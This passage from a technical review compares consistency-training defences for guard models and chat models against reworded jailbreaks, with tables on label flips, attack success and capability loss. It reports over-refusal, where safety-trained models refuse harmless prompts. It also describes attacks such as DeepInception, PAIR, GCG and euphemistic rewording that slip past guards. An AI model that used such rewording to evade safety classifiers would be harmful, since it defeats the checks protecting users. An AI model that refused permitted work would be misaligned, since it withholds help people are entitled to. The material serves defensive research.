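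The scores are difficult to interpret, however, because all three components grow as two prompts become more different. A high score may mean that the nearest accepted prompt was not really a paraphrase. The results for one guard model, SafeUnlearn, suggest that this happens. It accepted only 303 prompts, which can belong to at most 303 of the roughly 2,000 clusters. Most refused prompts therefore had no accepted version in their own cluster and must have been compared with prompts that began as different requests. Yet every refusal counted as confused at a threshold of 0.60. A count of the clusters that a model partly accepted and partly refused would be easier to trust, but Anonto and colleagues do not report one.

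Variants in the same cluster may also differ in meaning. A variant needed a similarity of only 0.60 to its original, and some variants deliberately softened or hardened key words, which can change how harmful a request sounds or is. The team used classifiers to decide what was harmless and accepted scores from 0.30 to 0.70, the middle of the scale, where classification is least certain, so some refusals may have been correct. The team also detected refusals by phrases such as "sorry", which can appear in a helpful answer.

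ParaGuard compares finished models, so it does not show whether training on reworded attacks makes this inconsistency better or worse. Adding refusals for many wordings of a harmful request could make a model refuse more of the similar harmless requests, as in the past-tense experiment, or could make it rely less on individual words. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) supports adding such harmless requests to the training data. It trains models on pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for an explanation and the other asking the model to argue for a cause. On pairs absent from training, false refusals fell sharply while the model still refused most of the harmful prompts. Consistency training targets the inconsistency directly.

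## Guard models trained to score paraphrases alike

Most guard models give each text a score and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. Augmentation adds paraphrases as extra labelled examples, whereas consistency training penalises the guard for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently.

### Consistency loss and extra labelled examples

Write g(x) for the score of a text x, y for its label and x̃ for a paraphrase. With squared errors, the two methods minimise

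augmentation: (g(x) − y)² + (g(x̃) − y)²

consistency: (g(x) − y)² + α(g(x) − g(x̃))²

where α sets the weight of agreement between the two scores. The second term of the consistency loss contains no label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled text, as UDA does. But agreement alone is not enough, because a guard that gives every text a score of 0.7 agrees with itself perfectly. Consistency training is also no safer than augmentation when a rewording has lost the harmful request, because it pulls the paraphrase towards the wrong score.

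*reWordBench* (2025) compares the two losses on reward models, which developers use to score answers when training chat models. The researchers paraphrased answers with Llama-3-70B and set α to 10. They measured how often each model preferred the better of two answers, before and after altering the text. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for paraphrases and for other alterations not used in training.

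| Test category | Paraphrases: ordinary training | Paraphrases: labelled rows | Paraphrases: consistency loss | Other alterations: ordinary training | Other alterations: labelled rows | Other alterations: consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 15.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
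| Reasoning | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 19.3 | 16.6 |

In all four categories, consistency loss generalized better to unfamiliar alterations than training on labelled rows did. Results on paraphrases were mixed, and labelled rows did better in the safety category.

On the altered safety examples, the ordinary model was the most accurate at 75.3%, compared with 73.1% for the consistency-trained model and 72.6% for the model with labelled rows. The two robust models lost less accuracy because they started lower, so a smaller fall does not always mean a better model. The training data contained no explicit safety examples, which may explain why this category benefited least.

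### Counting label flips

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, applied consistency training to six open guard models, two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Each guard estimates the probability that a chat model's response is safe, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as "safe". In one example, a guard gave 0.98 to a plain apology for not answering but 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations."

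They reworded only the responses, whereas a jailbreak attacker chooses the wording of the prompt and influences the wording of the answer only indirectly. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset for detecting hate speech, and the study did not cover adversarial attacks. Its results therefore bear on guards that check outputs, and do not show whether a guard would recognise a reworded jailbreak. The same loss could be applied to prompts, but in early tests for *reWordBench*, paraphrasing prompts worked less well than paraphrasing answers.

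The label flip rate is the share of original responses for which the guard gives at least one paraphrase the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos report it separately for originals that the guard scored as confidently unsafe (scores up to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 and above). Before consistency training, the rates were as follows.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
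|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

A flip from unsafe to safe is more dangerous than the reverse, because rewording gets a harmful answer past the guard model. The reported rate of these flips is high, but it counts a response if any of its paraphrases flips, so it can far exceed the rate for a single paraphrase. If each response had ten paraphrases, and each flipped independently with a probability of 6.7%, about half of the responses would have at least one flip. Pinneri and Louizos do not state how many paraphrases each response had.

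The unsafe rates also seem to come from very few responses. They match fractions of small numbers, such as 5/14 for 35.71% and 17/32 for 53.12%. For Llama Guard 8B, the flip rate among all responses scored below 0.5 was 59.09%, or 13/22, so its unsafe rate of 50% probably comes from at most 22 responses. The safe group was much larger, since the paper elsewhere reports a rate of 0.05% for it, which requires at least about 1,800 responses.

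### Choosing the common target

For each set of n paraphrases, Pinneri and Louizos compute one target score p̂ and minimise the mean absolute distance from it,

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where pᵢ is the guard's score for paraphrase i. The loss has no labelled term, so the choice of target determines what the guard learns. They tried the mean, the median and a rule they call skew-aware.

The skew-aware rule first converts each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and then checks whether the scores have a long tail on one side. With Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ as the quartiles of the log-odds, the measure of skew is

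(Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the skew is positive and the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. The target is the 40th percentile if the scores are roughly symmetric.

Suppose five paraphrases of one response score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. The quartiles in log-odds are about −1.10, −0.85 and 2.20, so the skew is about 0.85 and the rule picks the 25th percentile.

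| Target | Value | Label at the target | Loss before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.52 | Safe | 0.324 |
| Median | 0.30 | Unsafe | 0.280 |
| Skew-aware | 0.25 | Unsafe | 0.290 |

The guard labelled three of the five wordings unsafe, but the mean score is just above 0.5, which counts as safe. Training towards that mean would make the guard label all five "safe". The labels would no longer flip between wordings, but if the response was harmful, the guard would miss every version of it.

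Pinneri and Louizos found that mean targets generally gave the lowest flip rates but pushed scores upwards, leaving some guards with no confidently unsafe responses. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of responses with human safety labels, fell by about 1%. Mean targets also left at least one smaller guard with no confidently safe responses, so the scores seem to have moved towards the middle rather than simply towards "safe".

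The skew-aware rule is less cautious than its full name, "skew-aware conservative aggregation", suggests. If the example is reversed, so that the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the mean is 0.48, but the rule picks 0.75 and pulls the two strongly unsafe scores towards "safe". It follows the larger cluster of scores, which is right only if the guard judged most of the wordings correctly.

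### Gains and the decision threshold

Training with the skew-aware target reduced the average flip rate by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. This average gives the confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe groups equal weight, although the safe group contains nearly all the responses. The next table shows this average and the flip rates on either side of the decision threshold, 0.5. Each cell shows the percentage before and after training.

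| Guard | Average flip rate | Flips, scored unsafe | Flips, scored safe | BeaverTails accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
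| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

For all six guards, flips became rarer among responses scored unsafe, but for five of them, flips became more common among responses scored safe. Most responses are scored safe, so the total number of flips may have risen.

For Llama Guard 1B, the flip rate among responses scored unsafe appears to have fallen because the trained guard scored more than twice as many responses as unsafe, while the number with a flip hardly changed. The rate before training, 79.49%, matches 31 of 39 responses, and the rate after, 36.78%, matches 32 of 87. The other percentages suggest a test set of about 2,000 responses. Flips among responses scored safe would then have risen from about 26 to 57, and total flips from about 57 to 89. The same calculation gives a rise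 for every other guard except Granite Guardian 2B.

Another weakness of the average flip rate is that it can fall even when no flips are removed. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by a constant, which makes a guard's scores more or less extreme but never moves one across 0.5, so it cannot remove a flip. Yet applying it to the untrained Llama Guard 8B cut the average flip rate from 44.5% to 20.3%, more than consistency training did, because it moved responses between confidence groups. It also lowered the rate more than training did for both ShieldGemma models. Pinneri and Louizos explain that such changes only redistribute responses between groups, but they use the same average for their headline gains.

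The accuracy gains come from changed labels, since temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. They range from 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, except for a negligible loss for Granite Guardian 2B. The doubled count for Llama Guard 1B suggests that part of the gain could come from a general shift towards "unsafe". Moving the untrained guard's threshold until it flagged as many responses as the trained one would test this, but Pinneri and Louizos do not report this comparison. Both ShieldGemma models remained below 50% accuracy, worse than a coin toss, so more consistent labels are of little use at this threshold.

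### Styles absent from training

Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the guards had learned more than the training paraphrases by having responses rewritten in four new styles: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains generalise, but the flip rates before and after training support this for only some guards and groups.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
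|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3 → 37.0 | 84.2 → 74.6 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9 → 27.3 | 91.3 → 82.3 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0 → 16.7 | 68.9 → 72.0 | 18.9 → 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3 → 16.7 | 88.1 → 78.4 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3 → 18.2 | 84.4 → 56.0 | 9.7 → 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6 → 25.0 | 90.7 → 56.3 | 11.5 → 10.2 |

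All six guards improved on confidently unsafe responses, and all but Granite Guardian 8B improved on ambiguous ones. Only three improved on confidently safe responses. ShieldGemma and the smaller Granite Guardian improved throughout, but both Llama Guard models and Granite Guardian 8B became more likely to reject a safe answer in at least one unfamiliar style.

Although the rates improved, more than half of the ambiguous responses still flipped for every guard after training. Training also changes which responses are in each group, because it changes the scores that define the groups. Keeping each response in its original group would give a cleaner comparison.

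### One small model as writer and judge

Qwen 1.5 4B, a small open language model, wrote the original responses and the paraphrases, then judged whether each paraphrase had kept the original meaning. A model that misreads a sentence while rewording it may well make the same mistake when checking the result. The unfamiliar styles reduce the overlap in vocabulary between training and testing. Pinneri and Louizos recommend human-written variants as a stronger test.

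They checked the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. In the main text, they report precision above 90% for highly similar pairs. According to the appendix, precision was 64% at the similarity level they adopted and passed 90% only when they kept just the judge's most confident answers, which included 6.5% of the true matches. They describe the confidence filter as optional, so it is unclear how strictly they filtered the training data.

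The 64% probably overstates the errors in that data. Only about a quarter of the rated pairs were true matches, whereas most deliberate paraphrases should be. The judge accepted 57% of true matches and about 10% of the others. If 80% of Qwen's paraphrases were faithful, the precision of the accepted ones would be

(0.80 × 0.57) / (0.80 × 0.57 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 96%.

This calculation assumes that the judge spots an unfaithful paraphrase as easily as an unrelated sentence, which is optimistic.

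Some published pairs differ in meaning. One pair paraphrases a statement that certain people "are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" as "They should go back to their own country." Llama Guard 8B first scored the original 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.02, which is arguably reasonable, since the paraphrase is a familiar xenophobic phrase. Training brought the scores closer, to 0.19 and 0.06, but the guard now rejects the bureaucratic original, which it had previously scored as borderline.

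### Rewording prompts instead of responses

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, altered the prompts themselves. They tested 13 guard models and two versions of Mistral-7B used as safety classifiers on 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. They did not train the models further, so the results show what consistency training on prompts would have to fix.

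Two of their tests are close to paraphrasing. In one, they rewrote each unsafe prompt with euphemisms, metaphors or ambiguous phrases, working by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. In the other, they reworded the DeepInception template but kept its logic. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each guard missed. In the template test, a prompt counts as missed if the guard missed it in at least one of five fictional settings.

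| Guard | Plain prompts | Veiled wording | Original template | Reworded template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 32% | 15% | 68% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 3% | 0% | 98% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 6% | 2% | 52% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 49% | 33% | 80% |

Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every prompt in the original template, safe or unsafe, but almost none of the unsafe prompts in the reworded one. Bassani and Sanchez infer that the Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models may have trained on DeepInception or similar attacks. If so, the guards detected a known attack but failed on a held-out rewording of it. Bassani and Sanchez describe the new template as more effective against all the guards, though Llama Guard 2 missed fewer prompts with it (81%, compared with 90% for the original). They did not test whether the new template still worked on a chat model.

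Granite Guardian also resisted other alterations, but it wrongly flagged many altered safe prompts. One mistyped letter per keyword raised the share of safe prompts flagged by the 3 2B version from 3% to 62%. Such a guard gives the same verdict on many wordings of a harmful request partly because it treats unusual text as unsafe. A flip rate measured only on harmful prompts would not reveal these false positives.

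Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested five detectors, including Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service, on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from two collections designed to trigger over-refusal. At their default thresholds, the detectors rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. As with refusal counts for chat models, a high rejection rate alone does not show that a detector scores paraphrases inconsistently.

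Punjabi's second measure tests whether a detector treats a prompt and its paraphrases as interchangeable. If it did, the original's score would be equally likely to take any rank among the paraphrases' scores. The observed ranks departed clearly from that pattern for all five detectors. Punjabi then set a separate threshold for each prompt to limit false alarms. False positives fell to 11–23%, but detection of harmful requests also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four detectors caught only 10–14% of harmful requests, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 42%.

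Newer evidence suggests that ordinary rewording matters less for some guards. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards for AI agents under six kinds of English paraphrase and compared how often their verdicts changed with the rate in a placebo condition. Averaged over the paraphrases, rewording raised that rate by at most 1.4 percentage points for any guard. Detection of harmful cases almost never fell, but false alarm rates sometimes shifted. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered the false alarm rate by 4.8 points for one guard and raised it by 3.0 for another.

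This does not directly contradict the 50% for Llama Guard 8B, because the new study averages over paraphrases, while the 50% counts every response with at least one flip. An extra flip probability of 1.4% per paraphrase would still give about a 13% chance of at least one extra flip in ten independent tries. A guard that is stable under paraphrase may also still miss unfamiliar attacks. The detection rates Young measured, for example, fell sharply on newly written prompts.

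## Language models trained to answer reworded requests as they answer plain ones

Consistency training makes a guard model score two wordings of a text similarly. A language model writes an answer instead of giving a score, so developers have to choose whether to match the words of its answers or the internal activations that produce them.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired each plain harmful request with a wrapped version that puts the same request inside a jailbreak. In a harmless example, the plain version might be "How long should I knead the dough?" and the wrapped version might put that question to a grumpy old baker. They trained the model to treat the wrapped version as it already treats the plain one, which for a harmful request means refusing.

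### Matching answers or activations

The method that matches answers is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), because earlier researchers developed it against biases such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The model first answers each plain request. Its answer y then becomes the training target for the wrapped version, with the usual loss for fine-tuning,

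L_BCT = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens in y and p_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to each one.

This differs from ordinary refusal training mainly in that the model writes its own refusals, so they follow its current guidelines and match its current abilities. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, so every target was a refusal. That left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. Without this filter, a model that answers the plain request would learn to answer the jailbreak too.

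Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the model updates for each token. If h(x) is the original model's residual stream for the plain request and h_θ(x̃) is that of the model in training for the wrapped one, the loss is

L_ACT = average over layers l and tokens t of ‖h_θ(x̃)ₗₜ − h(x)ₗₜ‖².

The two prompts differ in length, so the average covers only the run of identical tokens at the end of both. If the jailbreak text comes before the request, that run includes the whole request. If it comes after the request, the run can be as short as a single end marker, though ACT still reduced the success of such jailbreaks. A paraphrase or back-translation of the request may also leave little more than the end marker to compare. BCT doesn't have this limit because it only needs an answer for the model to copy.

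Irpan and colleagues tested the idea behind ACT before training anything. On sycophancy questions, they overwrote a small model's activations for the wrapped prompt with those for the plain one. The share of answers that resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%, but only to 65% when they overwrote a single layer.

### Fewer successful attacks, more refusals

The researchers measured attack success rate (ASR) on two collections of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, and measured over-refusal on harmless prompts that look harmful. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on refusals written by its predecessor.

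| Model | Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Predecessor's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
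| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Predecessor's refusals | 6.1% | 17.4% | 16.7% | 30.1% |

BCT blocked far more attacks than ACT but made both models refuse more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which are written like jailbreaks. ACT did much better on the older Gemma 2 models. On the 27-billion-parameter version, it reduced the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% without increasing over-refusal. Training Gemini with both losses together gave about the same result as BCT alone.

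Training on a model's own answers showed no consistent advantage over training on its predecessor's refusals. BCT stopped more attacks and refused more harmless prompts on Gemini, but did less of both on Gemma 3 27B. The models trained with BCT did score 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

Much of the over-refusal probably comes from the training data, which contained only harmful requests. WildJailbreak's harmful-only training run had the same problem. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless prompts with helpful answers to reduce over-refusal, but they left such prompts out to compare the methods in isolation. The over-refusal figures are rough because the two sets have only 86 and 105 prompts. On a sample of difficult cases, the researchers agreed with the automatic judge of over-refusal 79% of the time.

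The tests mixed jailbreaks that had appeared in training with others that had not, and Irpan and colleagues do not separate the results, so the overall ASR only roughly limits how well training could have carried over to unfamiliar jailbreaks. If half of the ClearHarm attacks were unfamiliar, Gemini's ASR on them could be from 0% to 5.8%. If only a tenth were unfamiliar, it could be as high as 29%. WildGuardTest is somewhat more informative because its prompts were already jailbreak attempts from another source. Gemini's ASR there after BCT was 8.4%, higher than on ClearHarm but far below the original 47.2%.

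### Training on the model's own mistakes

BCT fixes the target answers before training begins. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* argues that this encourages the model to memorise the surface form of the training examples. In its alternative, OPCT, the model in training answers the wrapped prompt itself. A frozen copy of the original model, which receives only the plain request, then scores each token of that answer. The score is

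δₜ = log p_θ(yₜ | x̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability. Training lowers the average of δ over the model's own answers.

Suppose the model in training begins its answer with "Sure". If it gives that word a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.01, δ is about 4.1, and training makes that opening less likely. If the model begins with "Sorry" instead, and its probability for that word is 0.3 while the frozen copy's is 0.95, δ is about −1.2, and training makes that opening more likely. This method therefore corrects the answers the model currently writes, whereas BCT trains it only on finished refusals.

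The researchers, at New York University, trained the models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. Each request had a jailbreak version, usually a role-play or invented scenario that PAIR had generated for *Rapid Response*. Some of these did not work on the models before this training, so the researchers generated replacements until more than 90% of the requests had a working attack. They then tested the models on 100 other HarmBench requests in the same format.

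They also used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model on 15 of the test requests. They then ran each attacker on 83 other test requests, with up to 40 tries per request.

| Model | Training | ASR, prepared attacks | ASR, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | BCT | 0.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | OPCT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
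| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | OPCT | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OPCT | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Both methods scored so close to zero on the prepared attacks that the test cannot distinguish them. Under the trained attacker, they differed clearly on the two Qwen models. The paper gives inconsistent figures for BCT under this attacker, including 12% and 4% for the Qwen models in the main text. The table uses the detailed results from the appendix, but OPCT does better than BCT in every set of figures.

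### New requests in a familiar format

No test request appeared in training, but the same program produced the training and test attacks, using the same kind of framing. For example, a model might train on a film scene about kneading dough and be tested on one about watering tomatoes. It would pass if it had learned to refuse anything set in a film, whether or not it recognised the request. The low ASR on prepared attacks therefore shows that refusals carried over to new requests inside role-plays and scenarios, but it is weak evidence that they carry over to new wordings.

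The team reports no tests on new wordings or held-out strategies. They could have tested new wordings by having a different tool or a person reword the training requests and their jailbreaks. They could have tested held-out strategies with ciphers or many-shot prompts, which are also among the attacks in the *Rapid Response* benchmark.

The trained attacker partly fills the gap, because it writes new prompts and adjusts them to the model's replies. But its instructions include PAIR attacks from the training set as examples, so it probably stays close to the same kinds of scenario. OPCT's results are good evidence of robustness to new wordings within one family of attacks.

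Testing the models on harmless role-plays would show whether they had learned to refuse the role-play format. The paper reports that BCT caused much more over-refusal than OPCT on gpt-oss-20b, but gives no figures for over-refusal after jailbreak training.

The team's sycophancy experiment came closer to testing new wordings. The training prompts contained hints such as "I think it's B", and the test hints came from 60 templates, such as "My intuition is telling me it's X". On Qwen3-8B, hints raised the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion by 10.3 percentage points before training, 6.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.5 after OPCT. The order was the same for the other two models. The paper does not rule out that some of the templates also appeared in training.

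*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) matches activations in more parts of the model and also applies consistency training to prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports lower attack success on open reasoning models, again with attackers trained against each defended model.

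### What the training cost

The New York University team also tested the jailbreak-trained models on difficult science questions (GPQA), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and following exact instructions (IFEval).

| Model | Training | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
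| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

OPCT preserved capabilities better overall, but "minimal degradation" understates the losses. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and all three models got worse at following instructions.

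With BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5% on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options. The model therefore usually failed to give a usable answer at all. Its perfect record against attacks may partly reflect the same failure, since a model that can't give usable answers won't help an attacker either.

This collapse is probably not inherent in BCT. The team used a learning rate ten times higher for BCT than for OPCT and went through the 100 examples five to nine times, while Irpan and colleagues went through their larger datasets once. In the latter's sycophancy experiments, Gemma 3 models scored at least as well on MMLU after BCT as before, though Gemini scored about five points lower. If both methods were tuned equally carefully, OPCT's advantage might be smaller.

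### Whether training needs attack wordings at all

All these experiments train on jailbreaks. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, also tried training on plain harmful requests alone. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. For each selected head, it multiplies the output by

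α = exp(λ tanh(q·w/√d + b)),

where q is the head's normalised query (the vector it uses to decide which tokens to attend to), d is the length of q, and w and b are learned. With λ = log 5, α lies between 1/5 and 5, so the method can turn a head down or up but cannot change the direction of its output. It learns which 20% of heads to adjust at the same time as it learns how to adjust them. The adjustment applies only while the model reads the prompt.

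Obidov and colleagues trained models on 15 harmful prompts with refusals and 15 harmless prompts with the original model's answers. The harmful prompts in the standard mix were five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG attacks. Other runs used 15 harmful prompts of a single kind. The table shows averages over five open models. The columns for human-written jailbreaks and PAIR are calculated from the results for each model.

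| Harmful training prompts | Rejected, all nine attack types | Rejected, human-written jailbreaks | Rejected, PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 57.2% | 48.9% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain | 96.44% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 plain, 5 human-written, 5 GCG | 96.58% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 10.1% |
| 15 human-written | 98.32% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 11.1% |
| 15 GCG | 97.18% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 11.4% |

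Training on plain requests alone worked almost as well as training on the mix. The gap was 0.14 percentage points, or about 15 of 10,575 test prompts, and repeating the mixed training with three random seeds changed the average by about as much. At least with this method, a model can learn to reject many jailbreaks without training on any.

However, the average overstates how well training on plain requests works. One of the nine attack types is the plain request, and six others are automated searches for strings of characters that make the model comply. Only the human-written jailbreaks and PAIR disguise the request in ordinary prose. Against those two, about 6% of attacks succeeded after training on plain requests, compared with between 1% and 2% after training on human-written jailbreaks. Training on the jailbreaks also slightly increased over-refusal.

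The mix did worse than plain requests on human-written jailbreaks, although it included five such jailbreaks. Almost all of that difference came from two models, DeepSeek-7B and OpenChat-3.5. With so few training examples, the particular prompts chosen may matter as much as their type. When Obidov and colleagues increased the mix to 60 harmful prompts, rejection of human-written jailbreaks rose to about 98%. They do not report a run with 60 plain requests.

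They also let PAIR refine its attacks against the defended models, which had been trained only on plain requests. Average rejection fell to 81.5%, from 93.8% on PAIR attacks prepared in advance. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 78.3%, not much more than the 71.5% it rejected without the defence. The paper does not include the same test on models trained on human-written jailbreaks, which would show whether training on attack wordings helps more against an attacker who adapts.

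A small set of human-written jailbreaks seems worth collecting for a developer who uses AttentionSwitch. There is less reason to add reworded copies, since 15 originals were enough to bring rejection above 98% on these tests. None of the tests used past-tense questions, back-translations or paraphrases of the training attacks, so reworded copies could still help against those.

Ordinary fine-tuning may need attack wordings more than AttentionSwitch does, though Obidov and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on plain requests alone. AttentionSwitch adjusts models that already refuse about 90% of plain harmful requests, and it can only strengthen or weaken what their attention heads already compute. That restriction may be why it works well with only 15 examples. When Obidov and colleagues let the method adjust every head, average rejection after training on the mix fell from 96.6% to 92.3%.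 Fine-tuning can change every weight, which leaves more room to fit the training examples in ways that do not generalize. Fine-tuning on the same mix achieved 96.1% rejection, but the models then answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless instructions.

Earlier experiments suggest the result would be worse. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, fine-tuning on plain prompts protected far less against human-written jailbreak templates than fine-tuning on jailbreak-like prompts did. GPT-4o also answered most of the plain requests it had refused once they were reworded in the past tense.
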